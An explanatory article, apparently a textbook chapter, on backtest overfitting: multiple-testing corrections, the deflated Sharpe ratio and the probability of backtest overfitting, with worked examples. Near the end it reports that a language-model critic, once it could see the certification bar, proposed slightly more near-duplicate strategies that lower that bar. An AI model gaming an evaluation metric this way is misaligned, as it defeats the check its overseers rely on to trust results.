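The same six researchers had previously reported a success on the Tokyo data in *Quantum Temporal Convolutional Neural Networks for Cross-Sectional Equity Return Prediction* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested a neural network containing a small simulated quantum circuit. They reported a Sharpe ratio of 0.538 ± 0.042, compared with 0.313 ± 0.036 for the best conventional model, an improvement of 72%. The results table lists five independent runs, but the 2026 study attributes the headline figure to a single random seed.

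The test covered 22 days, because the team kept only every eleventh trading day to save computing time. If the ratio of 0.538 is annualized, as the 2025 paper defines it, 22 test days give a 95% interval of about ±6.6. If it is daily, the interval is about ±0.42. The published margin of ±0.042 is about a tenth of the narrower interval, so it can't include the uncertainty from testing on so few days. The team acknowledged that 22 days gave limited statistical power and left a longer backtest for later.

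In 2026 they scored the old model's saved predictions on all 241 days that the data allowed. Their public code had left out the annualization. The model's annualized Sharpe ratio was 5.2 on the original 22 days and 1.80 over all 241, with an interval from −0.03 to 3.79, a p-value of 0.07 and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.54 for the longer period. The quantum model still came first among the nine they re-scored. But its daily rankings had the weakest correlation of the nine with the stocks' later returns, so its profit probably didn't come from skill at ranking. The model may still have some skill, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the original error bars suggested.

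The researchers also found a programming error in the old public code. When a company splits each share in two, the price halves overnight without any loss to investors, so a backtest must rescale the earlier prices. The code applied this adjustment in the wrong direction, which created false daily returns of up to 2,300% in the features. Training with more random seeds would not have exposed the error, because every run would have used the same faulty features.

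### What repeated runs are good for

Repeated runs measure how much a model's predictions depend on chance. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation*, a 2026 statistical paper, defines a method as stable if its prediction for the same case varies little from seed to seed. A simple check for a stock classifier is to count how many picks change between runs. If two runs of the invented classifier share only 30 of their 50 picks, the other 20 depend on the seed. An investor who retrains such a model every quarter will also pay for some trades that don't reflect new information.

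*End-to-End Parametric Portfolio Policies for Cross-Asset Futures Timing*, a 2026 study of futures trading, used a transformer whose Sharpe ratio varied widely with the random seed. Averaging runs from three seeds removed much of the variation and made the model competitive with standard trading rules, but adding more seeds changed little. The variance formula predicts this pattern, because averaging a few runs removes most of the training noise and averaging more does not reduce the market noise.

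Repeated runs also help compare two versions of a model on the same days, because much of the market noise affects both and cancels out. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* compares a network whose quantum circuit was trained with an otherwise identical one whose circuit kept its random starting values. Each version's Sharpe ratio had an interval of more than ±1.1, but the difference between them was 0.008 with a standard error of 0.0075, so the researchers could conclude that training the circuit made practically no difference. A repeat on 2,000 US stocks, where every model lost money, gave a difference of −0.002.

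That precision depended on the two versions making nearly identical trades. In *Beyond Differences* (2026), which compares methods for estimating the effect of a treatment, the choice of test cases accounted for a median of 70% to 88% of the variance in the differences between methods, depending on the measure. More seeds would have helped little, and the researchers concluded that the test data limited what they could detect. Similarly, when the Tokyo study compared the trained circuit with a network that had no circuit, it could rule out only Sharpe ratio differences of 0.5 or more.

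An average of five seeds still contains some training noise. The Tokyo researchers had not saved the exact code for their first results, so they retrained all the network models with the released version. The averaged Sharpe ratios changed by up to 0.25 over the 500 test days and by up to 1.66 on a separate 135-day test. On the shorter test, the transformer ranked first in one set of runs and sixth in the other. The trained and untrained circuits stayed within 0.02 of each other on that test.

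An average is useful only if it includes every run. Researchers who try several seeds and report only the best have picked a lucky result, just as if they had tried several models and reported only the best. The Tokyo researchers therefore counted every combination of model and seed as a trial when calculating their deflated Sharpe ratios.

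## How many models were tried, and how to correct for it

A trial is any model, setting, feature set or rule whose performance the builder saw before choosing which one to report. The Tokyo researchers counted 55 trials because each run was another chance to get a good result by luck. If the builder of the invented classifier had tried just five unrelated models with no skill, the best of them would on average have beaten the index by as much as the classifier did in the five test years.

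### The best of many skill-less models

Over *y* years, the measured annual ratio of a model with a true Sharpe ratio of zero varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√y. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, approximate the expected ratio of the best of *N* such models, assuming that the models are independent:

expected best ≈ (1/√y) × [(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

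Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *p*, γ is about 0.577 and *e* is about 2.718. On average, one draw in *N* exceeds Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N). The best draw is sometimes far above that level, so the formula takes a weighted average of that level and a higher one. For ten models the two levels are 1.28 and 1.79, and their weighted average is 1.57.

| Independent skill-less models tried | Expected best ratio, 1 year of data | 5 years | 10 years | Years that keep the expected best at 1 |
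|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 1.03 | 10.6 |

The last column is the minimum backtest length. A rougher upper limit on this length, 2 × ln(N) years, is easier to compute and gives 7.6 years for 45 models. Most of the inflation comes from the first few trials. Over five years of data, going from one trial to ten raises the expected best Sharpe ratio by 0.70, while going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by only 0.33.

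The second row shows the paper's best-known result: with five years of data, trying 45 variations of a strategy gives an expected best ratio of 1, even if none of them has any skill. Bailey and colleagues write that a researcher who tries more than 45 is "almost guaranteed" to find a strategy with a ratio of 1, which overstates the result. Under their own assumptions, the best of 45 reaches that ratio about 44% of the time, and raising the chance to 95% takes about 235 variations.

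*Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) describes an online tool that demonstrates overfitting on random prices. The tool tries every combination of entry day, holding period, stop loss (the loss at which the strategy closes a position) and direction. With holding periods of up to 20 days and stop losses of up to 23%, there are 20,240 combinations. In the paper's example, the best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 on the prices used in the search and −0.18 on the rest.

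### Simulated markets with nothing to predict

Nikolopoulos measured the same effect on 2,520 days of random returns, about ten years of trading. In each simulation, a researcher tries a number of skill-less strategies, keeps the one whose t-statistic is furthest from zero, and then runs it on later data that played no part in the choice. Each row below averages 1,000 simulations and ignores the signs of the t-statistics:

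| Strategies tried | Winner's average t-statistic, in-sample | Same winner, walk-forward | Winners that look significant in-sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 1.90 | 0.81 | 40.2% |
| 50 | 2.52 | 0.82 | 92.3% |
| 100 | 2.79 | 0.82 | 99.9% |
| 200 | 3.00 | 0.81 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 3.48 | 0.80 | 100% |

A single strategy with no skill has an average absolute t-statistic of 0.80, so the strategies that won the search had no advantage on new data. The in-sample figures are somewhat higher than those in the first table because the simulated researcher can also bet against a strategy that reliably loses, which doubles the number of candidates.

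Nikolopoulos uses these simulations to audit a builder's whole workflow. The builder runs every step, from preprocessing and tuning to the timing of trades, on simulated markets where no forecast can be exploited. If the winners still earn significant profits in the walk-forward period, the workflow must be producing those profits, for example by scaling features with averages from the full history.

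The audit uses five kinds of market to expose different faults. One is pure noise. In two others, calm and turbulent periods alternate or cluster, which exposes rules that have access to future volatility. In the fourth, all returns move with a common factor that earns nothing on average. In the fifth, recorded prices bounce between bid and ask prices, so a workflow with badly timed trades shows profits nobody could earn.

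One of the paper's case studies is a deep-learning model that traded a fund tracking the S&P 500. It held positions on 69% of calm days and 89% of volatile ones, but its alpha after 2015 was 0.39% a year, with a p-value of 0.93. On 30 simulated markets without predictability, the same workflow also traded more in volatile periods, 79% of the time compared with 69%. The model traded more in volatile markets because volatility pushed its scores past fixed trading thresholds, not because it forecast opportunities there.

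The audit can miss real skill, and it can pass a worthless workflow. When Nikolopoulos planted a strong, frequent signal in the simulated returns, the walk-forward test detected it every time. When the signal was weak and active only after rare, extreme moves, the test detected it 4.8% of the time, no more often than it would pass noise. The simulations also contain only returns, so they can't expose restated accounts or missing bankrupt companies in the builder's real database. A builder could also tune a workflow until it passes, so Nikolopoulos suggests that the auditor keep some simulation settings secret.

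### Counting trials that resemble each other

The expected-maximum formula assumes independent trials, but a builder's trials are usually variations on one idea. Changing the invented classifier's holding from 50 stocks to 55 would hardly change its returns, so the second trial adds little chance of a better result by luck. The effective number of trials is the number of independent trials that would inflate the best result as much as the correlated ones did.

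Nikolopoulos estimates it from the correlations between all pairs of trials:

effective number = N² / (sum of all squared correlations, counting each trial with itself)

For two trials with correlation ρ, this equals 2/(1 + ρ²), which is 2 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are identical. For 100 trials with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, it is 3.9.

The formula works well when trials fall into groups of near-copies. Nikolopoulos simulated 500 skill-less strategies, divided into ten groups of identical strategies. The formula gave 10.1 effective trials, and the winning strategy's average t-statistic was 1.90, the same as for the winner among ten independent strategies.

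The formula for the effective number of trials can undercount badly when the trials are only moderately alike. For 500 strategies with pairwise correlations of 0.6, it gave 2.8, but the winner's t-statistic averaged 2.56, about what 50 independent strategies produce. In a search over 400 settings of a gradient-boosting model on pure noise, the formula gave 2.9, the winner's t-statistic again averaged 2.56, and 88% of winners looked significant. A correction based on three trials would have been far too lenient. It is more reliable to run the actual search on data without predictability and record how well the winner performs.

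Two classifiers may give almost the same probabilities to 500 stocks and still choose different stocks near the cutoff, so correlations between their scores can understate the number of effective trials. In the simulations, 1,000 sets of scores with correlations of 0.9 counted as 1.2 effective trials. After thresholds turned the scores into trades, they counted as up to 3.3, and the best model's average t-statistic rose from 1.82 to as much as 2.66. A builder should therefore estimate the number of effective trials from correlations between portfolio returns, not between predicted probabilities.

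### Trials nobody recorded

Every correction requires a count of the trials, but Bailey and colleagues noted in 2016 that academic articles and investment proposals almost never disclose it. The missing trials include ideas the builder abandoned after a quick look, and predictors that researchers tested, discarded and never published before the project started. A paper summarized in AQR's *Machine Learning* recommends disclosing the discarded results, because an outsider can't judge the best result without them.

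Reusing a holdout also creates hidden trials. Harvey and Liu describe a researcher whose strategy fails its out-of-sample test, and who then revises it and tests it again on the same data. If the builder of the invented classifier tested ten unrelated versions with no skill on years 11 to 15, the chance that at least one would do as well as the invented classifier is about three in four.

Nikolopoulos's walk-forward results show that a holdout used once, after the model is chosen, gives an unbiased estimate of performance however many trials came before. Bailey and colleagues argue that a holdout can't show whether a backtest is representative, because it doesn't account for the number of trials. Their argument holds for a holdout that influenced the choice of model.

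Automated systems can contaminate a holdout without anyone intending it. Li, Liu and Liu (2026), in *VST*, tested language-model agents that search for trading signals. The agents that reviewed results could see outcomes from the test period and pass advice back into the search. The researchers therefore treated the test period as part of the search and kept a separate, later holdout that no agent could access. On that holdout, the median signal from each of the eight methods they compared underperformed the benchmark.

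Computer scientists have developed ways to limit overfitting from repeated use of the same test data. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) describes the Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed for machine-learning competitions where entrants submit many versions to one hidden test. Entrants are told only whether a new version beat the previous best by at least a set amount. Small chance gains go unreported, so entrants learn much less about the quirks of the test data.

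Record keeping is a simpler remedy. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models that read company news can predict the returns of S&P 500 stocks. They logged every filter, model and strategy variant they evaluated, fixed their analysis plan in advance, and kept the 2026 test prices locked until the plan was final. The log held 545 trials when they evaluated their trading strategies and 1,620 after they later searched for conditions under which the models' signal was stronger. Of 75 combinations of model and condition, eight passed a strict rule on two quarters of validation data, with Sharpe ratios as high as 6.8. In the test period, five of the eight changed sign and the other three were small.

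### Raising the bar for p-values

The simplest corrections adjust the p-value for the number of tests. A strategy with no skill has a 5% chance of passing a 5% test, so the chance that at least one of ten independent ones passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Harvey and Liu apply this correction to a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over twenty years and a single-test p-value of 0.0008. If it was the best of 200 strategies, the adjusted p-value is 0.15. A single strategy with that p-value would have a Sharpe ratio of 0.32, so the correction cuts the original ratio by more than half.

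Bonferroni's method multiplies every p-value by the number of tests, *N*. It limits the chance of even one false discovery however the tests are correlated, but it is too strict when they are strongly correlated. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and can accept more strategies. It multiplies the smallest p-value by *N*, the next by *N* − 1 and so on, and raises any adjusted value that would be lower than the one before it to match that one.

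False-discovery control has a looser aim, which is to limit the expected share of false strategies among those that pass. Harvey and Liu use a version by Benjamini, Hochberg and Yekutieli (BHY). It multiplies the *i*-th smallest p-value by N/i and by the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which keeps the method valid under any correlation. Their example has six strategies:

| Original p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | BHY |
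|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0050 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0090 | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0128 | 0.077 | 0.051 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0135 | 0.081 | 0.051 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0450 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.060 |
| 0.0600 | 0.360 | 0.090 | 0.060 |
| Strategies below 0.05: five | one | two | four |

Harvey and Liu favor BHY for finance because investors can usually tolerate a few false strategies. BHY limits the expected share of false strategies among all those that pass, so it suits a fund that trades dozens of strategies better than someone building a single classifier. Holm and BHY also require the p-values of all the discarded models, while Bonferroni requires only their number.

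All of these corrections reduce weak results much more than strong ones. Harvey and Liu took two known strategies and assumed that each was the best of 100 tried. Buying stocks with high earnings relative to their price had a t-statistic of 2.99, and its Sharpe ratio fell from 0.43 to 0.16. Betting against beta, which favors stocks that move less than the market, had a t-statistic of 7.29, and its ratio fell only from 0.78 to 0.71. Many practitioners halve a backtested Sharpe ratio, which cuts the first strategy's ratio too little and the second's too much.

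For a published predictor, the relevant trials include those run by other researchers. Harvey, Liu and Zhu found that researchers had tested at least 316 factors to explain differences in stock returns. According to Zheng (2026), *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, they concluded that a newly claimed factor needs a t-statistic above 3 instead of 2. The minimum returns that Harvey and Liu calculate for 300 tests imply thresholds of about 3.3 with the BHY correction and 3.8 with Bonferroni. Zheng also cites a replication of 452 published return patterns in which 65% failed the usual threshold of 1.96 and 82% failed one of 2.78.

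A fixed t-statistic hurdle of 3 is easy to apply when the number of trials is unknown, but it doesn't rise as the builder tries more models. In Nikolopoulos's simulations, the best of 200 strategies with no skill had an average t-statistic of 3.00. The hurdle is also too high for detecting modest skill in a short test period. With a margin ratio of 0.5, the invented classifier would need about 36 test years to reach it.

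### Resampling the whole search

When the builder has kept the returns of every trial, resampling can account for their actual correlations. White's Reality Check, which Halbert White published in 2000, does this in four steps. Suppose the builder tried 100 versions of the classifier over 60 months:

1. The builder computes each version's lead over the index in every month, then subtracts the version's own average lead, so that all 100 have an average of zero.
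2. A computer draws 60 months at random in short blocks, using the same months for every version. Versions that rose and fell together still do so.
3. It records the highest average lead among the 100 versions in this artificial history.
4. After 1,000 repetitions, the builder counts how often the best artificial lead was at least as large as the real one. If it happened 180 times, the p-value is 0.18.

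Testing many poor models can make the Reality Check miss a good one. Step 1 raises a heavily losing version's average to zero, and if that version's returns are also very volatile, it will often produce the best artificial lead. Peter Hansen's test of superior predictive ability (2005) reduces the problem by dividing each lead by its standard error and by no longer raising the averages of clearly poor versions to zero.

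Both tests show only whether the best version beat the benchmark. The Romano–Wolf method identifies which versions did. It compares the best remaining version with the resampled maximum, removes that version if it passes, and repeats the test on the rest until none passes. Like Holm's method, it limits the chance of making any false discoveries.

These tests avoid estimating an effective number of trials, but they depend on a complete list of the trials. Nikolopoulos objects that in machine learning the true number is often hidden in automatic tuning or in the builder's own adjustments. The artificial histories also reuse the 60 actual months, so they can't include a type of market that those months lacked.

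### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, combine the expected maximum with the uncertainty of a measured Sharpe ratio. The calculation starts with a threshold SR₀, the ratio that the best of *N* skill-less trials would be expected to show:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, which takes the place of the theoretical 1/y. As *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a tutorial with code, illustrates, a wider spread of ratios raises the threshold for any number of trials. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then:

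DSR = Z( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ × SR + (γ₄ − 1)/4 × SR²) )

Z is the cumulative normal distribution, SR is the winner's ratio and T is the number of periods. Both ratios are per period. The skewness γ₃ and kurtosis γ₄ work as they do in the formula for the minimum track record length.

Suppose a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over 60 months and its returns are normally distributed. The monthly ratio is 1.5/√12, or 0.433. If the strategy was the only trial, the threshold is zero, the number inside the brackets is 0.433 × √59 / 1.046, or 3.18, and the score is 99.9%.

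If it was instead the best of 100 trials whose annual ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 × 2.53 = 1.27 a year, or 0.365 a month. The number inside the brackets falls to 0.068 × √59 / 1.046 = 0.50, and the score falls to 69%, below the 95% researchers usually require.

The number of trials matters more than anything else in this example:

| Trials | Threshold (annual ratio) | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
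|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.9% |
| 7 | 0.69 | 96% |
| 10 | 0.79 | 93% |
| 100 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 39% |

The strategy would pass if the 100 trials were similar enough to count as seven independent ones. Non-normal returns matter much less here. A skewness of −0.72 and a kurtosis of 5.78 would lower the score for 100 trials from 69% to 66%.

The 69% means that if the true ratio were 1.27, a 60-month backtest would show a ratio below 1.5 about 69% of the time. It is not the chance that the strategy has skill. A score above 95% is evidence that the true ratio is higher than the best ratio expected from luck alone, which is a much stronger claim than a true ratio above zero. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.8 would be valuable, but the test is designed to reject it.

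This makes the deflated Sharpe ratio stricter than Bonferroni in the example. As the best of 100, the strategy would need a measured Sharpe ratio of about 2.1 to reach a deflated Sharpe ratio of 95%. With Bonferroni and a one-sided 5% test, about 1.6 would be enough, and the strategy's measured ratio of 1.5 would have an adjusted p-value of 0.07.

The variance V is a weak point of the method because it depends on which models the builder tried. The threshold rises with V, so including several absurd models that lose heavily raises it, while trying near-copies of one mediocre model lowers it. In a search through skill-less models over five years, the Sharpe ratios should have a standard deviation of about 0.45, so the 0.5 in the example is close to what luck alone would give. If the standard deviation is much smaller, the trials were probably too similar to show how high a ratio luck could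 produce.

Correcting for the number of models tried can reverse a favorable result. The strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio in Dehkordi and colleagues' study scored 1.50 after trading costs in a seven-month test, but it held only one stock on each side on a handful of days. Its deflated Sharpe ratio, calculated for 545 trials, was 0.024.

### What strict hurdles cost

Corrections that reject lucky models also reject some real ones. Harvey and Liu note that a researcher who splits 1,000 observations evenly between searching and testing may miss real strategies because of bad luck in the shorter in-sample period. Searching on 900 observations would find more of them, but the remaining 100 are too few to separate good strategies from bad. They suggest using a lenient in-sample cutoff, such as a p-value of 0.2, then an out-of-sample test, and keeping only the strategies that also pass a multiple-testing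 correction on the full data.

Zheng measured the cost by planting real strategies among false ones. Each simulation had 40 candidates, five of which earned a constant extra return every day, and 322 days of data for choosing among them. Without hurdles, the researcher adopted the candidate with the highest Sharpe ratio. With hurdles, a candidate also had to score at least 95% on the deflated Sharpe ratio, have a positive average return in at least three of four subperiods, stay profitable without its five best days, and have a long enough record. Zheng ran 400 simulations for each size of edge:

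| Real strategies' extra return per year | Their true Sharpe ratio | False picks without hurdles | Simulations in which any candidate passed the hurdles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 59% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 1.3 | 24% | 4.7% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 1% | 60% |
| 81% | 5.1 | 0% | 100% |

In the second row, where a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.3 would be a major find, the hurdles rejected every candidate in 95% of the simulations. All the candidates that passed were real. Zheng compared the hurdles with a rule that rejected the unfiltered choice at random, equally often, and 20% of the picks that survived that rule were false. The hurdles therefore did better than random rejection, although the comparison rests on only about 19 adoptions.

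Whether the hurdles were worthwhile depends on how much an investor loses by choosing a false strategy. In these simulations, a false strategy earned nothing extra and lost only trading costs. An investor without hurdles would have chosen a real strategy, earning 20% a year, about three times out of four, for an average gain of about 15% a year. An investor with hurdles would have earned about 1%. The investor without hurdles did better only because one candidate in eight was real. If one in a thousand were real, nearly all the strategies chosen without hurdles would be false.

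Some rejections of real strategies are avoidable. In a version of the simulation based on the returns of Chinese exchange-traded funds, the hurdles at first rejected every real strategy, including those with t-statistics of 4. Zheng had used total returns, so the market's swings hid the strategies' smaller, steadier gains. When Zheng used returns above the benchmark instead, 98% of the simulations with t-statistics of 4 ended in a real strategy.

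### An automated search with a rising bar

Researchers usually apply these corrections after the search, but Gençay built the deflated Sharpe ratio's threshold into the search itself. In each search, a language model proposed a trading strategy, a program backtested it (on data from 2017 to 2021 for stocks and 2007 to 2016 for exchange-traded funds), and a critic (also a language model) used the result to guide the next proposal, for up to 100 strategies. After every trial, the program recalculated the threshold from the number and spread of the Sharpe ratios so far. It certified a strategy only if its Sharpe ratio was above the threshold both when tested and at the end of the search. Three of the searches stopped after eight or nine trials because the threshold had stayed above their best Sharpe ratio.

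Gençay fixed the rules before starting and ran 53 searches with two language models, most of them on 453 US stocks and some on 39 exchange-traded funds. All 16 searches without the bar reported a strategy, while 36 of the 37 searches with the bar produced no certified strategy. On later data, the 95% interval around the chosen strategy's Sharpe ratio included zero in every search. The one certified strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.58, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54.

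The 36 rejections are weaker evidence against the strategies than they appear, because they partly reflect a high bar. If each search had consisted of 100 independent trials without skill, the best would have beaten its expected value, and so passed, in roughly four searches out of ten. Gençay's trials were far from independent. By a method based on the main patterns in their returns, 100 of them were equivalent to only six to eight independent trials, and a simpler formula gave 10 to 32. Using the effective number would have lowered the bar by 0.19 to 0.36. The later data could rule out only large gains, because the intervals typically extended about 0.9 on each side. Gençay planted no strategies with real skill in the search, so we can't tell from the study how many the bar would have missed.

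Using the effective number of trials inside the search would create a different problem, because the search program could lower that number by generating near-duplicates. Near-duplicates can lower the bar even with the full count. A mediocre copy raises the bar slightly by adding a trial, but lowers it more by narrowing the spread of the ratios.

In the worked example, the strategy with a ratio of 1.5 was the best of 100 trials whose ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, and the threshold was 1.27. Adding 30 trials with exactly average ratios cuts the standard deviation to 0.44 and the threshold to 1.15. The strategy's score rises from 69% to 77%, although the added trials provide no new evidence about it.

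Gençay tested this by inserting 30 near-average duplicates into 12 recorded sequences of trials, and the bar fell by a median of 0.18. Setting a minimum for the spread in advance, based on earlier searches, reduced the fall to 0.05, and a rule that the bar can never go down prevented it entirely. When the critic could see the bar, 69% of the candidates were near-duplicates of earlier ones, compared with 65% when it could not, which hints that a language model might drift toward the loophole. The difference disappeared under the rule that the bar can't fall. With three searches per setting, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

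## The probability of backtest overfitting

The probability of backtest overfitting evaluates how the builder chose a classifier, while corrections for the number of trials, such as the deflated Sharpe ratio, evaluate the chosen classifier. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) defines it as the probability that the candidate with the best in-sample performance ranks below the median candidate out-of-sample. In-sample here means the data the builder uses to compare candidates, not the data used to train the models.

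Suppose the builder of the invented classifier tried 100 versions and kept the one with the highest Sharpe ratio. The probability of backtest overfitting describes that selection rule, applied to those 100 versions over the backtest period. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) points out that the method applies only when someone has to choose among several strategies, so a single strategy has no such probability.

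A p-value and the deflated Sharpe ratio both compare the best version with what luck would produce. The probability of backtest overfitting compares the versions only with each other, so it can be very low for 100 versions that all lose money if the same one reliably loses the least. Bailey and colleagues therefore also calculate a probability of loss, the chance that the version that did best in-sample loses money out-of-sample.

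### Combinatorially symmetric cross-validation

Bailey and colleagues estimate the probability with a procedure they call combinatorially symmetric cross-validation:

1. The builder puts the returns of all *N* candidates into one table, with a row for each date and a column for each candidate. For 100 versions over 60 months, the table has 60 rows and 100 columns.
2. The builder cuts the rows into an even number of equal blocks of time, such as ten blocks of six months.
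3. Half of the blocks form the in-sample half and the rest the out-of-sample half. The builder goes through every possible split. Ten blocks give 252 splits, and the 16 blocks that Bailey and colleagues suggest for most cases give 12,870.
4. In each split, the builder finds the candidate with the highest Sharpe ratio in-sample and ranks it among all candidates out-of-sample, from 1 for the worst to *N* for the best.
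5. Dividing the rank by N + 1 gives a relative rank ω, and λ = ln(ω/(1 − ω)) is negative when the winner falls below the median.
6. The estimate is the share of splits in which λ is zero or less.

The table should contain only returns from dates the models did not train on, such as those from a walk-forward test. If training dates were included, a version that had memorized its training labels would look best in every block of the training years, and the procedure would give a probability of overfitting near zero.

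A toy case with four blocks and three versions of the classifier is small enough to work by hand. The entries are each version's lead over the index in percentage points, and the average lead replaces the Sharpe ratio:

| Version | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Y | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4.00 |
| Z | −2 | 1 | −1 | 6 | 1.00 |

There are six ways to choose two blocks out of four:

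| In-sample blocks | In-sample averages (X, Y, Z) | Winner | Out-of-sample averages (X, Y, Z) | Winner's place out-of-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2.5, 4.5, −0.5 | Y | 1.0, 3.5, 2.5 | First |
| 1 and 3 | 4.0, 3.5, −1.5 | X | −0.5, 4.5, 3.5 | Last |
| 1 and 4 | 3.0, 4.0, 2.0 | Y | 0.5, 4.0, 0.0 | First |
| 2 and 3 | 0.5, 4.0, 0.0 | Y | 3.0, 4.0, 2.0 | First |
| 2 and 4 | −0.5, 4.5, 3.5 | Y | 4.0, 3.5, −1.5 | Second |
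| 3 and 4 | 1.0, 3.5, 2.5 | Y | 2.5, 4.5, −0.5 | First |

The winner comes last once and second once. Second of three is the median, where λ is zero, and counting it gives an estimate of 2/6, or 33%. Counting only ranks below the median would give 1/6, or 17%. This ambiguity shrinks as the number of candidates grows, and Bailey and colleagues recommend many more than ten.

### Hard cases

If the three versions were identical, they would tie in every split. The finance software library fynance gives tied candidates their average rank and counts a winner at the median as overfit, so its estimate would be 100%. Counting only winners below the median would give an estimate of zero. Neither figure is informative, because choosing among identical versions makes no difference.

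The estimate also doesn't measure how good the candidates are as a group. Adding ten points to every entry in the toy table would make all three versions excellent but leave the estimate at 33%, because their order would stay the same in every split. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of backtest overfitting can be high when all the candidates are good and perform about equally well. Luck then decides which of them performs best in-sample.

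Adding bad candidates distorts the estimate in the opposite direction. If the toy case gains three versions that lose five points in every block, the version that came last of three in one split now comes third of six. The estimate falls from 33% to zero, although the choice among the three serious versions is as unreliable as before. Bailey and colleagues therefore warn against including trials that are bound to fail. They also warn that hiding trials leads to an underestimate, but dropping the worst ones raises the median and can raise the estimate.

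Automated searches make it harder to decide which trials belong in the table. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) applied the procedure with 16 blocks to a language model's search, using software that ensured every recorded trial had a column. Bailey and colleagues recommend including only the final result of a guided search, in which each trial influences the next. If a language model learns from its early failures, keeping them in the table lowers the median and makes the later strategies look like more reliable choices.

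When none of the candidate strategies has any skill, the in-sample winner is equally likely to rank in the top or bottom half out-of-sample, so the estimated probability of overfitting should be near 0.5. The course chapter *Backtesting and Validation* simulated 200 such strategies over 240 months and got 0.60. After it gave ten of them a true annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.5, the estimate fell to 0.21.

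Bailey and colleagues got much higher values in their own simulations, which contained one candidate with a chosen Sharpe ratio and 99 candidates with none:

| Sharpe ratio of the chosen candidate | 100 candidates, 1,000 days | With 200 candidates | With 2,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| 1 | 0.7–0.8 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.4–0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.2–0.3 | 0–0.04 |

The first row is close to 1, not 0.5, because they adjusted each skill-less series to have a Sharpe ratio of exactly zero over the whole period. A series that did well in one half then had to do badly in the other, so the in-sample winner almost always finished near the bottom. Real skill-less strategies have no such constraint. With independent returns and no adjustment, even the second row should be below 0.5, since a skill-less winner would land in the bottom half about half of the time and the good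 candidate less often.

Bailey and colleagues checked their procedure against a direct calculation. The average error was 2.1 percentage points, and the largest was 9.9 points (24.7% instead of 14.8%). The direct calculation assumed the same adjusted data, so the check supports the procedure's arithmetic more than the high values in the table.

The same arithmetic partly explains another of their findings, that the winners with the highest in-sample Sharpe ratios tend to have the lowest ones out-of-sample. Each candidate's two halves add up to one fixed record, so if the same candidate wins in two splits, the split with the better in-sample half must have the worse out-of-sample half, even if the candidate's skill is steady.

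The procedure detects only one of the two ways a lucky period can dominate the backtest. Suppose version Z gained 30 points in block 4 instead of 6. It would have the best average over the whole history, 7 points against 4 for Y, and the builder would choose it. But out-of-sample, Z comes last in all three splits where block 4 is in-sample, and the in-sample winner comes second or last in the other three. The estimate rises to 100%, or 67% with the strict count, which is a useful warning about Z.

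Suppose all three versions gained an extra 30 points in block 4 because they held technology stocks during a boom. Their order would not change in any split, so the estimate would stay at 33%, although about three quarters of Y's total lead would come from that block. The procedure can't detect luck that every candidate shares, or shared errors such as a data leak or an unrealistic trading cost.

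### How to read a value of 0.5

A value of 0.5 means that picking the candidate with the best backtest did no better, on these data, than picking one at random. It doesn't mean the strategy has a 50% chance of being worthless or of losing money. The candidates may all be worthless or all equally good, or one may be better than the rest but the record is too short to identify it. A builder who gets 0.5 can avoid the unreliable choice by holding equal amounts of all the candidates and testing whether that combination beats a fair benchmark.

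The probability of backtest overfitting can help distinguish a real pattern from noise when Sharpe ratios are similar. For example, Bailey and colleagues searched 8,800 trading rules based on the day of the month, using about four years of random prices. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, but the probability of backtest overfitting was 55%. They then added a gain to the prices on the first five trading days of each month and repeated the search. The best Sharpe ratio was slightly higher, at 1.54, while the probability fell to 13%.

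Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting models whose probability of backtest overfitting is above 0.05, which is also the usual cutoff for a p-value. If there is no skill, a valid p-value falls below 0.05 one time in twenty. The probability of backtest overfitting has no such guarantee, and how often it falls below 0.05 by luck depends on how similar the candidates are and how long the record is.

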